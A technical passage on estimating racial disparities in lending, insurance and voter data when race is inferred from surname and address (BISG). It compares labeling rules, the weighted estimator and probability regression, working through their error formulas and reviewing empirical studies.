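Two studies had already raised doubts about disparities measured with BISG. Baines and Courchane compared the annual percentage rates that different groups paid on roughly 190,000 mortgages, without adjusting for credit scores or other factors. Using reported race, they found that Black borrowers paid 14.1 basis points more than white borrowers (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Using BISG, they found a gap of 26.4 basis points. The Hispanic-white gap rose from 19.0 to 29.7. Asian borrowers paid less than white borrowers, by 5.2 basis points using reported race and 7.3 using BISG.

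Researchers often cite these figures in discussions of thresholding, but Baines and Courchane produced them by putting the BISG probabilities themselves, not labels, into a regression. That method has its own errors. Their evidence about labels is the pattern of missed applicants described above. The association that commissioned the study represents companies with an interest in the result, but the study's error rates point in the same direction as the CFPB's.

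Despite these errors, they recommended leaving anyone with a probability below 50% out of the count of harmed customers. That would exclude many real members of the group. In the CFPB's 2014 mortgage test, whose figures they reproduce, 4,777 of the 11,871 Black applicants (40%) had a BISG probability of being Black below 50%.

The other study came from a federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared several proxies with the race that mortgage applicants reported and found that BISG predicted it best. Chen and colleagues cite the study, along with Baines and Courchane's, as evidence that BISG exaggerates disparities. For analyses that need labels, Zhang proposed the highest-probability rule. In those data, it estimated differences in mortgage pricing more accurately than the practices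 then in use, though that doesn't make it correct in general. Based on the formula, the improvement may be because a rule that drops no one usually misses fewer members of each group than a high cutoff does.

A newer test found an error in the opposite direction. Fisher and colleagues, who work at or with the company Stratyfy, used 54,248 applications for home-purchase loans in the Los Angeles area in 2023. Because the public data omit surnames, the researchers drew one at random for each applicant from the surnames of the applicant's reported racial group, and repeated this 10,000 times. The true approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for white applicants. A 50% cutoff, the highest-probability rule and the weighted estimator all gave ratios closer to 100%, so they understated the disparity, mostly because they overestimated the approval rate for Black applicants.

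The makeup of the file is a likely cause. Only 1,823 of the applicants were Black. If a rule wrongly labeled 2% of the other 52,425 as Black, it would add more than 1,000 people to the group, most of whom probably had a better chance of approval. The area's racial makeup was also a poor guide to the applicants' because 45% of residents were Hispanic, but only 17% of applicants were.

The design may also have favored an underestimate. Fisher and colleagues drew surnames at random within each group, so surnames were unrelated to income or approval among applicants of the same race. In real data, Black applicants with distinctive surnames may differ financially from those called Miller or Smith, and then whether an applicant is labeled Black would be related to their finances. Even so, the test shows that thresholding does not always exaggerate a disparity.

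### Labels miscount groups even when the probabilities are right

Even with correct probabilities, labels are wrong about some individuals, such as the Black Jacksons in the mostly white tract described earlier. They can also miss a whole group. Suppose a tract has 1,000 applicants, each with a 30% probability of being Black and a 70% probability of being white. If these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, 300 of the applicants are Black. The highest-probability rule labels all 1,000 applicants white, and an 80% cutoff drops them all.

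If an audit covers many such tracts, its average for Black people will come entirely from people who live elsewhere. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025) warn in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* that labels may identify people least reliably where their group is a small minority, and that these people may face the most discrimination.

They also prove that, with calibrated probabilities, the highest-probability rule can inflate a group's share by no more than the average probability that the proxy gives to groups other than a person's own. In the tract, the proxy gives each of the 700 white applicants a 30% probability of being Black, and each of the 300 Black applicants a 70% probability of being white. The average is 42%, so the limit is 42 points, and the rule inflates the white share by 30. The limit is zero only if the proxy identifies everyone's group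 with certainty.

Dong and colleagues measured the miscount in a national voter file from the data company TargetSmart, which gives each voter both probabilities and a label. The labels essentially follow the highest-probability rule. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, the labels undercounted Black voters by 28.2%, or more than 400,000 people, and overcounted white voters by 10.1%.

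The researchers then separated errors in the probabilities from errors due to labeling. Adding up the probabilities gave a total 16.3% below the true number of Black voters, and labeling removed another 11.9 percentage points. The probabilities overstated the number of Asian voters by 10.8%, but the labels understated it by 20.1%. A company that improved its probabilities by reducing this overcount could therefore end up with labels that miss even more Asian voters.

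In 48 of the 50 states, the labels gave a lower count of voters of color than the probabilities did. The exceptions were Hawaii, where the largest group is Asian, and New Mexico. In North Carolina, the labels also exaggerated differences between counties by making mostly white ones look even whiter.

In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow and colleagues report a similar miscount with standard BISG in Florida. Assigning each voter to the most probable group overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

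### Choosing labels together

For tasks that require labels, Dong and colleagues propose choosing them for the whole file at once. Their method, aggregate posterior matching, adds up the probabilities to find how many people should be in each group. It then chooses the set of labels that matches those counts and has the highest total probability.

For example, three people have probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20% of being Black, with the rest of each person's probability on being white. The expected number of Black people is one. The highest-probability rule labels all three white, while matching labels only the first person Black. In the tract where everyone has a 30% probability of being Black, matching labels 300 people Black, although the data give no basis for choosing which 300.

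Matching is an extreme case of a more general method, which chooses the labels that maximize

γ × (average probability of the chosen labels) − (1 − γ) × Σ |labeled share of *r* − target share of *r*|.

The sum runs over every group *r*, and the analyst picks γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, only individual accuracy counts, which gives the highest-probability rule. As γ approaches 0, the group totals take priority, which gives matching.

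Dong and colleagues compared these rules to an 80% cutoff and to random labels drawn from each person's probabilities. The last column of the table is the sum of the differences between the labeled and true shares of all five groups in North Carolina.

| Rule | Labels that were correct | Total error in group shares |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| 80% cutoff | 92.8% of those labeled | 35.2 points |
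| Matching, whole state | 84.1% | 7.4 points |
| Matching, county by county | 83.4% | 7.4 points |
| Random draw | 77.6% | 7.4 points |

Matching halved the error in group shares but barely changed individual accuracy. The 80% cutoff had higher accuracy, but this was measured only on the 68% of voters it labeled, and the group shares among those voters were the furthest from the true shares.

Because matching takes its targets from the probabilities, it repeats any error in their totals. In North Carolina, its estimate of the number of Black voters was still 16.3% too low. When Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with public data and other versions of BISG, two versions seriously undercounted white voters, and matching gave less accurate group shares than the highest-probability rule.

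Correct totals also do not guarantee a correct disparity. In Table A, the highest-probability rule labels 100 people *a* and 100 people *b*, which are the true numbers, yet the estimated disparity is 100 points instead of 40. Matching the totals across both neighborhoods would leave every label unchanged. Matching them within each neighborhood, with a random choice among people with equal probabilities, would label 70 people *a* in the rich neighborhood and 30 in the poor one, and the expected disparity would be the correct 40 points. But it still could not detect the within-place differences in Tables B and C.

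Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly whenever possible. They repeated Argyle and Barber's study of voter turnout by race and income, using scores from the random forest that Argyle and Barber had trained to correct BISG. Labeling each person with the highest-probability group biased the turnout estimates, and matching reduced the bias. Using the scores without labels eliminated the difference from the results based on self-reported race.

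## The weighted estimator, which splits each person across groups

Because the weighted estimator divides each person among the groups in proportion to the proxy probabilities, it needs no cutoff and drops no one. For group *u*, it gives

estimated approval rate = Σ [P(*u* | *Z*) × *Y*] ÷ Σ P(*u* | *Z*),

where both sums run over everyone in the file, and *Y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

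Suppose three loan applicants have probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% of being Black, and the remaining probability for each is of being white. A lender refuses the first and approves the other two. The estimated Black approval rate is (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 1.5, or 40%, and the white rate is (0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 1.5, or 93%.

Chen and colleagues presented this estimator as new in 2019, but health researchers had already argued for using probabilities instead of labels. In 2008 McCaffrey and Elliott, who both worked on BISG, compared ways of testing for a difference between two groups when group membership is unknown. Substituting the probability of membership for the missing yes-or-no variable usually detected a real difference more often than classifying people first. They recommended this method as easy to carry out and interpret. However, it is closer to a regression on the probabilities than to a weighted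 average, and their argument was about detecting differences, not estimating their size correctly.

### Four lending patterns

In Table A, the lender approves all 100 people in the rich neighborhood, who each have a 70% probability of belonging to *a*, and nobody in the poor one. The weighted estimator assigns 70 of the approvals to *a* and 30 to *b*. Each group's probabilities add up to 100 people across both neighborhoods, so the estimated approval rates are 70% for *a* and 30% for *b*, which equal the true rates.

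In Table C, the lender approves 77 people in the rich neighborhood and 23 in the poor one. The estimated rate for *a* is 0.7 × 77 + 0.3 × 23 = 60.8%, and the rate for *b* is 0.3 × 77 + 0.7 × 23 = 39.2%. The true rates are 65% and 35%.

The next table adds Table B and the earlier example of a lender that approves 80% of *a* and 60% of *b* in both neighborhoods.

| Lending pattern | True disparity | Thresholded | Weighted |
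|---|---|---|---|
| Table A: only the neighborhood matters | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Table B: *b* does better than its neighbors | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Table C: *b* does worse than its neighbors | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |
| Only the group matters | 20 points | 8 points | 3.2 points |

Weighting is closer to the truth in the first three rows, but in the last row it misses most of the disparity and does worse than thresholding. An auditor also can't assume the truth lies between the two estimates, because both are too high in Table B and too low in the last row.

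### Deriving the error

To derive the error formula, consider all the people with the same proxy information, such as surname and address area. Let *p* be the share of them who belong to group *u*, *y* the share whom the lender approves, and *j* the share who both belong to *u* and get approved.

The weighted estimator credits group *u* with *p* × *y*, as if approvals were spread evenly between the group and everyone else in the set. The correct figure is *j*. Averaging over everyone in the file and dividing by P(*u*), the group's share of the file, gives

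- weighted estimate = average of (*p* × *y*) ÷ P(*u*),
- true approval rate = average of *j* ÷ P(*u*),
- bias = −average of (*j* − *p* × *y*) ÷ P(*u*).

The quantity *j* − *p* × *y* is the covariance of group membership and approval among people with the same name and address. It is positive if members are approved more often than the others, and negative if they are approved less often. The bias of a group's estimated rate is therefore the negative of the average covariance, divided by the group's share, as Chen and colleagues prove.

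In the rich neighborhood of Table C, 56 of the 100 people belong to *a* and get a loan, so the covariance for *a* is 0.56 − 0.70 × 0.77 = 0.021. In the poor neighborhood it is 0.09 − 0.30 × 0.23, which is also 0.021. Half the applicants belong to *a*, so the bias is −0.021 ÷ 0.5, or −4.2 points, which is the difference between the weighted estimate of 60.8% and the true rate of 65%. For *b* the bias is +4.2 points, so the estimated disparity is 8.4 points too small.

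With two groups, the covariance for *a* equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in approval rates between *a* and *b* in that set, so

error in the disparity = −average of [*p*(1 − *p*) × within-set difference] ÷ [P(*a*) × P(*b*)].

This formula does not include differences between places. In the three-neighborhood simulation by Chen and colleagues, the weighted estimate stayed correct however strongly approval depended on income, as long as the two groups had similar incomes within each neighborhood. The estimate was wrong when the two groups' incomes differed within each neighborhood.

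The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 50%, where the proxy is least informative, and zero when the proxy identifies everyone's group with certainty. In the last row of the table above, the neighborhoods are 70% and 30% *a*, and the weighted estimator recovers 3.2 of the 20 points. If they were 95% and 5% *a*, it would recover 16.2. A better proxy therefore helps if its probabilities are correct.

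### When the estimate is too small or too large

Suppose Black applicants have a lower approval rate than white applicants with the same surname in the same neighborhood. The weighted estimator splits each of these applicants' approvals across groups by the same percentages, so it credits some white approvals to the Black average and makes the measured disparity too small. McCartan and colleagues prove that the estimator understates the disparity whenever the disadvantaged group does worse at every combination of surname, place and any other information in the proxy.

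If the disadvantaged group instead does better than its neighbors, as in Table B, the estimate is too large and can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the lender approves 60% of *a* and 90% of *b* in the rich neighborhood, and 30% of *a* and 60% of *b* in the poor one. Group *b* has the higher approval rate overall, 69% against 51%, but the weighted estimator gives 56.4% for *b* and 63.6% for *a*.

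An auditor without data on race cannot observe these within-place differences. Chen and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge to judge their direction. If an auditor has good reason to think that Black applicants do no better than white applicants with the same name and address, the true disparity is at least as large as the weighted estimate. This is an advantage over thresholding, whose error has two sources that often work in opposite directions.

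### Mortgage applications

The weighted estimator understated both the Black-white and the Hispanic-white gap in approval rates on the 17 million mortgage applications that Chen and colleagues used to test thresholding.

This follows from the theorem, because in most tracts white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbors. Adding surnames to the location-only proxy would probably have reduced the error, since fewer applicants would have had probabilities near 50%.

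For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the understatement was very slight. Far fewer people lived in tracts where these applicants did worse than their white neighbors.

### Small-business loans

Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found a similar understatement with BISG itself in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (2023). They studied applications from 2017 to 2019 to Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards small-business loan applications to lenders. Nobody had recorded the applicants' race, so the researchers inferred it from photographs, mostly from LinkedIn profiles. A model trained on pictures of startup founders first classified the photographs, and people then reviewed every one.

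They checked this measure on borrowers from the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal loan program during the COVID-19 pandemic, who had reported their own race. The correlation between being labeled Black from the photograph and self-reporting as Black was 0.87, compared with 0.37 for labels based on BISG.

To calculate approval rates with BISG, the researchers gave each applicant a random label, so someone with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labeled Black. Averaged over many draws, the approval rates are essentially the same as those from weighting.

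| Race measure | Black approval rate | Non-Black approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6.2% | 8.5% | 2.3 points |
| BISG | 7.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |

BISG understated the gap by over 43%. When the researchers compared Black applicants with white applicants only, the gap was 2.5 points using photographs and 1.4 using BISG. A regression controlling for lender, year and amount requested gave gaps of 1.8 and 1.1 points, respectively.

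The approval rates for each combination of labels explain the result.

| BISG label | Black in photograph | Not Black in photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Not Black | 6.7% | 8.5% |

In both rows, Black applicants did worse than other applicants with the same BISG label. Weighting understates a disparity when this happens.

Greenwald and colleagues also suggest that if regulators judge lenders by BISG, a lender can improve its figures by approving more people with a high BISG probability of being Black, whatever their race. In a numerical version of their model, a lender that does this appears to approve 8.07% of each group but actually approves 7.15% of Black applicants and 8.24% of others.

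The Lendio figures give this explanation little support. In the model, approval rises with the BISG probability among people of the same race, but in the data, Black applicants with the Black label did worse than those without it, and the label made almost no difference for other applicants. Differences in wealth could hide such a response by lenders, but the understatement can occur without one.

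The error also varied by lender. Greenwald and colleagues calculated each lender's approval rate for Black applicants twice, once using photographs to identify race and once using BISG probabilities as weights. The difference between the two rates was near zero on average but large for many individual lenders. BISG tended to make banks look better and online lenders look worse, though this pattern was noisy. An auditor who ranks lenders by weighted estimates could therefore investigate the wrong ones.

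The study's sample is small and unusual. The researchers could classify the owners of only 11,190 of about 161,000 firms, because they required a profile that matched the business. Their version of BISG also used ZIP codes, which are less informative about race than the block groups in the CFPB's procedure. The understatement might be smaller with block groups.

### When the proxy includes everything behind the decision

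Weighting is exact in large samples when the proxy probabilities are correct and the decision depends only on information already in the proxy. People with the same proxy information then have the same chance of approval, whatever their race, so every covariance is zero. In Table A, the neighborhood determines both the decision and the proxy probability.

The lender in the opening example approves 90% of applicants with high credit scores and 40% of those with low scores. High scores belong to 80 of the 100 white applicants and 50 of the 100 Black applicants. If an auditor predicts race from the score, an applicant with a high score has a 50 ÷ 130 probability of being Black, and one with a low score has a 50 ÷ 70 probability. The lender approves 117 people with high scores and 28 with low ones. The estimator assigns 45 + 20 = 65 of these approvals to Black applicants and 72 + 8 = 80 to white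 applicants. These totals match the actual approvals for each group. An auditor who knew only that half the applicants were Black would give everyone a 50% probability and find no disparity.

McCartan and colleagues describe a similar case in hiring. A manager who never learns applicants' race may still react to racial cues in their names and addresses. If the proxy includes all the information the manager uses, the weighted estimator measures the resulting disparity correctly.

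To use this condition in an audit of an algorithm, the auditor needs the probability of each race given a person's surname, address and all the model's inputs together. The condition seems well suited to such audits because a company can list every input, but the probabilities are hard to get. Census tables give race by surname and by place. They do not include credit scores, missed payments or bank balances, let alone combinations of them. Ten inputs with five levels each have almost 10 million combinations.

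BISG avoids a similar problem by multiplying separate tables for surname and place. An auditor could try to add a term for each input, but would need to know how that input is distributed within each racial group. Multiplying these terms would also assume that the inputs are unrelated among people of the same race. Credit scores and missed payments are related, so the resulting probabilities would be wrong.

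Leaving out the inputs brings back the original error. Fisher and colleagues call the independence condition "unsound" in most fair-lending contexts, because race is related to approval through economic differences that surname and address only partly capture.

### Adding the outcome to the proxy

An auditor can avoid listing every input by adding the outcome to the proxy. Among people with the same surname, address and loan decision, the decision does not vary, so its covariance with race is zero.

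Table C shows why this works. In the rich neighborhood, 73% of the approved applicants belong to *a*, compared with 61% of the refused ones. A proxy based on location assigns 70% to both. Using separate percentages for each neighborhood and decision, the weighted estimator assigns 56 + 9 = 65 approvals to *a*, which is correct.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, built two proxies on this idea. The first, contextual BISG (cBISG), calculates the probability of race *r* for someone with surname *s*, place *g* and outcome *y* as

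P(*r* | *s*, *g*, *y*) ∝ P(*r* | *g*, *y*) × P(*s* | *r*).

The census supplies P(*s* | *r*), but no census table gives the racial makeup of a place's approved or refused applicants, so the auditor must estimate P(*r* | *g*, *y*) from a supplementary file in which race is known. Because such a file may contain few people from any one place, cBISG combines the file's counts with a fraction of the census counts.

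For example, a tract might have 600 white and 400 Black residents, and the supplementary file might contain 20 white and 30 Black applicants from the tract whom lenders refused. If the auditor counts each resident as a tenth of a person, the combined totals are 80 white and 70 Black. The estimated Black share of refused applicants is 47%, between the 40% in the census and the 60% in the file. In the researchers' tests, counting each resident as a small fraction of a person generally worked best.

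The formula assumes that surname is unrelated to both place and outcome among people of the same race. The assumption would fail, for example, if lenders treated Black applicants named Jackson worse than Black applicants named Miller.

The other proxy, Machine Learning Improved Contextual Surname Geocoding (MICSG), trains a model to predict race from the BISG probabilities, the outcome and any other available facts. This avoids multiplying separate tables but requires records with known race.

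Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues trained MICSG on 70% of a set of 1,459,501 mortgage applications from Delaware, Maryland, New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia, and tested it on the rest. The starting probabilities came from census tracts alone. MICSG added the decision, the reason for any refusal, the applicant's income and the loan amount. It estimated approval rates for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian applicants more accurately than the ordinary weighted estimator, whose errors were largest for Black and Hispanic applicants.

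A test of cBISG on about 200,000 North Carolina voters used party membership as the outcome and half of the voters for training. cBISG estimated the relation between race and party almost perfectly. BISG, BIFSG and fBISG all made consistent errors in the same direction, and these errors were largest for minority groups.

These tests gave the new proxies a large advantage. The mortgage model was trained on about a million records with known race, drawn at random from the same file as the test records. An auditor with such a sample could calculate the disparity directly. Contextual proxies would be more useful if a model trained on one lender's records worked for another lender, or one trained on mortgages worked for car loans, but the tests did not cover this. The relation between race and approval may differ between lenders, and the audit is supposed to measure that difference.

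Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest collecting race from a limited number of customers, possibly after the lender has made its decisions. McCartan and colleagues compare people with different surnames in the same place, which lets them obtain probabilities that take the outcome into account without records of individuals' race.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The bias theorem assumes that the proxy probabilities are correct for the people in the audit. If they are not, there is a further error even when race and outcome are unrelated among people with the same name and address. As long as the probabilities still add up to the right number of people in group *u*, this error is

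added bias = covariance of *Y* and (probability used − correct probability) ÷ P(*u*).

The covariance is now calculated over everyone in the file. A group's estimated approval rate is too high if the people who get approved are assigned probabilities of belonging to that group that are too high.

Suppose an auditor analyzes Table A with probabilities that are too close to 50%, giving everyone in the rich neighborhood a 60% probability of belonging to *a* instead of 70%, and everyone in the poor one 40% instead of 30%. The totals are still 100 people in each group, but the estimated approval rates are now 60% and 40%, so the estimated disparity is 20 points instead of 40. With probabilities that are too extreme, 80% and 20%, the estimated disparity is 60 points instead of 40.

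Some errors don't change a group's average. If every Black probability in the file is too high by a relative 20%, both sums in the estimator rise by 20% and the estimated Black approval rate stays the same. But the other groups' probabilities must fall to compensate, so their averages can change.

In real files, miscalibration can raise or lower the estimated disparity. BISG overstates the white share of wealthy tracts, so its average approval rate for Black applicants may give too little weight to those who live there. If they are approved more often than other Black applicants, the average will be too low, which enlarges the measured disparity and may offset part of the usual understatement.

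The opposite can happen when BISG counts many people toward a small group they do not belong to. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove results on how sensitive estimates for small groups are to proxy errors. Suppose Black people make up 6% of a lender's applicants and 5% of those it approves, and the lender approves 80% of all applicants. The Black approval rate is then 0.05 × 0.80 ÷ 0.06, or 66.7%. If the proxy estimates the Black share of approved applicants at 5.5%, an error of half a percentage point, the estimated rate rises to 73.3%.

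In the Los Angeles mortgage test by Fisher and colleagues, miscalibration added to the weighted estimator's usual understatement of the disparity. The estimator's typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 10.6 percentage points. The true ratio was 13.1 points below equality, so an understatement of that size would hide most of the disparity.

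## Using inferred race in a regression

Because a raw gap may come from factors that a lender is allowed to consider, auditors usually run a regression to get an adjusted disparity. In its simplest form, a regression fits the equation

outcome = α + δ × (1 if Black, 0 if white) + γ × income + remainder.

The coefficient δ is the adjusted disparity between Black and white people with the same income. The remainder is the part of a person's outcome that the equation doesn't explain. With more than two groups, the equation has a term for every group except a reference group, usually white people.

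The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes adjusted gaps in denial rates for US mortgages. A value of 10 for Black applicants means lenders were 10 percentage points more likely to deny them than white applicants with the same attributes. One version of the model controls for the applicant's income, the amount and purpose of the loan, and whether there is a co-applicant. A larger version also controls for credit score, debt relative to income, loan size relative to the home's value, and the result from the automated underwriting system.

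Mortgage files record race, so the regression's race indicator (1 or 0) is usually known. For a car loan, the auditor has to replace it with an inferred label or a proxy probability. The CFPB's 2014 report did not explain how the bureau calculated disparities from the probabilities. In the 2018 comparison of proxies, Zhang assumed that the bureau used the probabilities directly in a regression.

### What a coefficient on a label measures

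Without controls, the coefficient on the label "Black" is the average outcome of people labeled Black minus the average outcome of people labeled white. This is the thresholded estimate, or the highest-probability estimate if everyone gets a label, so it has the same errors.

Xin and colleagues work out what happens when there are several groups. Call the amount by which a group's average differs from the white average its true effect, which is zero for white people. If labeling errors are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, the people labeled *j* differ from the true white average by

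Σ (share of people labeled *j* who belong to group *k*) × (true effect of *k*).

The sum runs over every group *k*. The coefficient for *j* is this mixture minus the same mixture for people labeled white.

Suppose Black customers pay $10 more on average than white customers. If 30% of the people labeled Black are white, the average for that label is $7 above the true white average. If 10% of the people labeled white are Black, the average for that label is $1 above the true white average. The regression then estimates a gap of $6 instead of $10. With only two groups, this is the shrinkage that *ℓBISG* derives for labels within a single place.

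A third group can reverse the effect. If the wrongly labeled 30% were Hispanic customers who pay $40 more than white customers, the average for the Black label would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40, or $19 above the white average. Xin and colleagues prove that mislabeling cannot widen the overall spread of group averages if, for every pair of groups, as many people are mislabeled in one direction as in the other. This condition is demanding, and even when it holds, the result does not rule out a wider gap between a particular pair of groups.

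### Car insurance prices in North Carolina

To see how much this matters in practice, Xin and colleagues matched car insurance prices to 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had driver's licenses and lived in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. The prices, from a comparison website, were average monthly premiums for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit, minimum liability coverage and a 2017 Honda Accord. Each voter got the average for their ZIP code, age group and gender.

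Xin and colleagues gave each person the label with the highest BIFSG probability, and 81% of the labels were right. Of the people labeled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black, but only 64.7% of Black voters (280,480 of 433,825) got that label. Nearly all the other Black voters (140,072) were labeled white, while only 82,036 white voters were labeled Black. The paper nevertheless describes the errors between the two groups as comparatively balanced.

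They ran three regressions. The first used reported race and the actual premiums. The second used the labels but replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race, so that only the mixing of groups could change the result. The third used the labels with the actual premiums, as an auditor would. The table gives the gaps from white voters in dollars a month.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
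|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The $1.71 figure follows from the mixture formula. Of the voters labeled Black, 73.9% were Black, 21.6% were white, and the rest were from other groups, so their average is $2.08 above the true white average. Of the voters labeled white, about 11% were Black and a few were from other groups, so their average is $0.37 above the true white average. The difference is $1.71, a third less than the true gap.

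Mixing made the category "other" almost meaningless. Only 20% of the people labeled "other" belonged to that category, and Black people and white people each made up a larger share.

With the actual premiums, however, the measured Black-white gap was $3.42, 29% too large. Mixing lowered the measured gap by $0.94, but something else raised it by $1.71.

### Why the gap grew instead of shrinking

The mixture formula assumes that Black voters labeled white pay the same average premium as Black voters labeled Black, which was not true in this file. BIFSG tends to label people as members of the predominant group where they live, and premiums were higher in ZIP codes with larger Black populations. A Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code was therefore likely to have a low premium and be labeled white. People labeled Black tended to live in ZIP codes with high premiums, and they included some white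 residents of those ZIP codes.

Xin and colleagues checked this by comparing the number of labels in each ZIP code with the number of people who had reported that race. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond what the statewide share would predict, the number of Black labels rose by about 122. The labels thus exaggerated how concentrated Black voters were. The corresponding figure for white voters was about 118. (The paper defines the labeling error as true count minus labeled count, but its results match its own totals only with the signs reversed.)

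They also found that labeling errors not explained by a ZIP code's racial makeup were related to its unexplained premiums. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 100 ZIP codes and the result for Black voters is barely statistically significant.

The way the data were built makes an overstatement more likely. Voters of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code have the same premium whatever their race, so race can be related to price only through where people live, their age and their gender. Apart from age and gender, this is the same situation as in Table A, where there is a difference between places but none within them. Real insurers also price on driving history and often on credit, which can differ between neighbors. In the small-business loan data that Greenwald and colleagues studied, Black applicants did worse than others with the same BISG label, and the proxy understated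 the gap.

### What controls do to the errors

Controls narrowed the true gaps in North Carolina but did not correct the error for Black voters. With age and gender held constant, the Black-white gap was $2.55 using reported race and $3.26 using inferred race. Xin and colleagues then added each ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate, which reduced the gaps to $1.74 and $2.27, still an overstatement of about 30%.

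For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted gaps were nearly identical with either measure of race. The Hispanic gap, for instance, was $1.08 with reported race and $1.14 with inferred race. The agreement may be luck, because it requires the shrinkage from mixing and the inflation from geography to cancel out.

Controlling for the ZIP code itself, along with age and gender in full detail, would have reduced every gap to zero, because nothing else affects these premiums. Labeling errors matter only when race, or something related to the labels, still affects the decision among people with the same values of the controls.

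Holding a factor constant can also change which people carry wrong labels. Suppose a lender charges Black borrowers 40 basis points more than white borrowers at every income level, and labeling errors are otherwise unrelated to price. Among low-income borrowers, 10% of the Black labels and 10% of the white labels are wrong, so the measured gap is 40 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1), or 32 basis points. Among high-income borrowers, 50% of the Black labels and 10% of the white labels are wrong, so the measured gap is 16 basis points. An auditor who reported the two income groups separately would wrongly conclude that the lender charges Black borrowers a smaller premium when their incomes are high.

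Colorado's draft test for life insurers would have used a regression on BIFSG labels, so these problems would apply to it directly.

### Putting the probability into the equation

Probability regression replaces the 1 or 0 for race with the proxy probability, and the slope is the estimated disparity. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, call this the linear estimator and the weighted estimator the probabilistic estimator.

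Suppose every applicant is either Black or white. One hundred applicants have a surname that gives them an 80% probability of being Black, and the lender approves 64 of them. Another 100 have a surname that gives them a 20% probability, and the lender approves 76. Approval falls by 12 points as the probability rises by 60 points, so the slope is −12 ÷ 0.6, or −20 points. Extending the line to 100% and 0% gives an approval rate of 60% for Black applicants and 80% for white applicants.

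Those rates fit both surnames, since 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64 and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76. They are the true rates if the lender treats Black applicants the same whichever surname they have, and does likewise for white applicants. The weighted estimator gives 66.4% and 73.6%, a disparity of only 7.2 points.

The two estimates always have a fixed relation. Take two groups, *a* and *b*, and let *p* be a calibrated probability of belonging to *a*. The weighted disparity is

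average of (*p* × *Y*) ÷ P(*a*) − average of [(1 − *p*) × *Y*] ÷ P(*b*).

Putting both terms over a common denominator, and using P(*a*) + P(*b*) = 1, gives

[average of (*p* × *Y*) − P(*a*) × average of *Y*] ÷ [P(*a*) × P(*b*)].

Because the probabilities are calibrated, *p* averages P(*a*), so the numerator is the covariance of *p* and *Y*. The denominator is the variance of actual membership, counted as 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. A regression slope has the same numerator but divides it by the variance of *p*. Therefore

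weighted disparity = slope × Var(*p*) ÷ Var(membership).

A probability varies less from person to person than a yes-or-no variable with the same average, unless it is always 0% or 100%. The ratio of their variances is therefore below one for any real proxy, so the weighted disparity always has the same sign as the slope but a smaller magnitude. In the surname example, the variances are 0.09 and 0.25, so the ratio is 0.36 and a slope of 20 gives a weighted disparity of 20 × 0.36 = 7.2.

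### When the slope is right and when it is absurd

The slope is correct in large samples if the probabilities are calibrated and name and place affect the outcome only through race. The approval rate among people with probability *p* is then

*p* × μ(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × μ(*b*) = μ(*b*) + *p* × [μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)],

which is a straight line whose slope is the true disparity. If place also matters directly, the regression attributes its effect to race. The next table applies both estimators to the earlier loan tables, in which one neighborhood is 70% *a* and the other 30%.

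| Lending pattern | True disparity | Weighted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group matters | 20 points | 3.2 points | 20 points |
| Table A: only the neighborhood matters | 40 points | 40 points | 250 points |
| Table B: *b* does better than its neighbors | 10 points | 18.4 points | 115 points |
| Table C: *b* does worse than its neighbors | 30 points | 21.6 points | 135 points |

In Table A, approval rises from 0% to 100% as the probability rises by 0.4, so the slope is 100 ÷ 0.4, or 250 points. The implied approval rates are 175% for *a* and −75% for *b*. In Table C, they are 117.5% and −17.5%.

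The size of the error follows from splitting the covariance of *p* and *Y* into a part between the two groups and a part within them. With calibrated probabilities, the part between groups equals the true disparity times Var(*p*), which leaves

error in the slope = average covariance of *p* and *Y* among people of the same race ÷ Var(*p*).

In Table A, that covariance is 0.084 for both groups and Var(*p*) is 0.04, so the slope is too large by 2.1, or 210 points.

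The weighted estimator goes wrong when race matters among people with the same name and address. The slope goes wrong when name or address matters among people of the same race. Both are usually true of lending to some extent, so the size of each effect decides which estimator does better. (Elzayn and colleagues use the two estimators together to bound the true disparity.)

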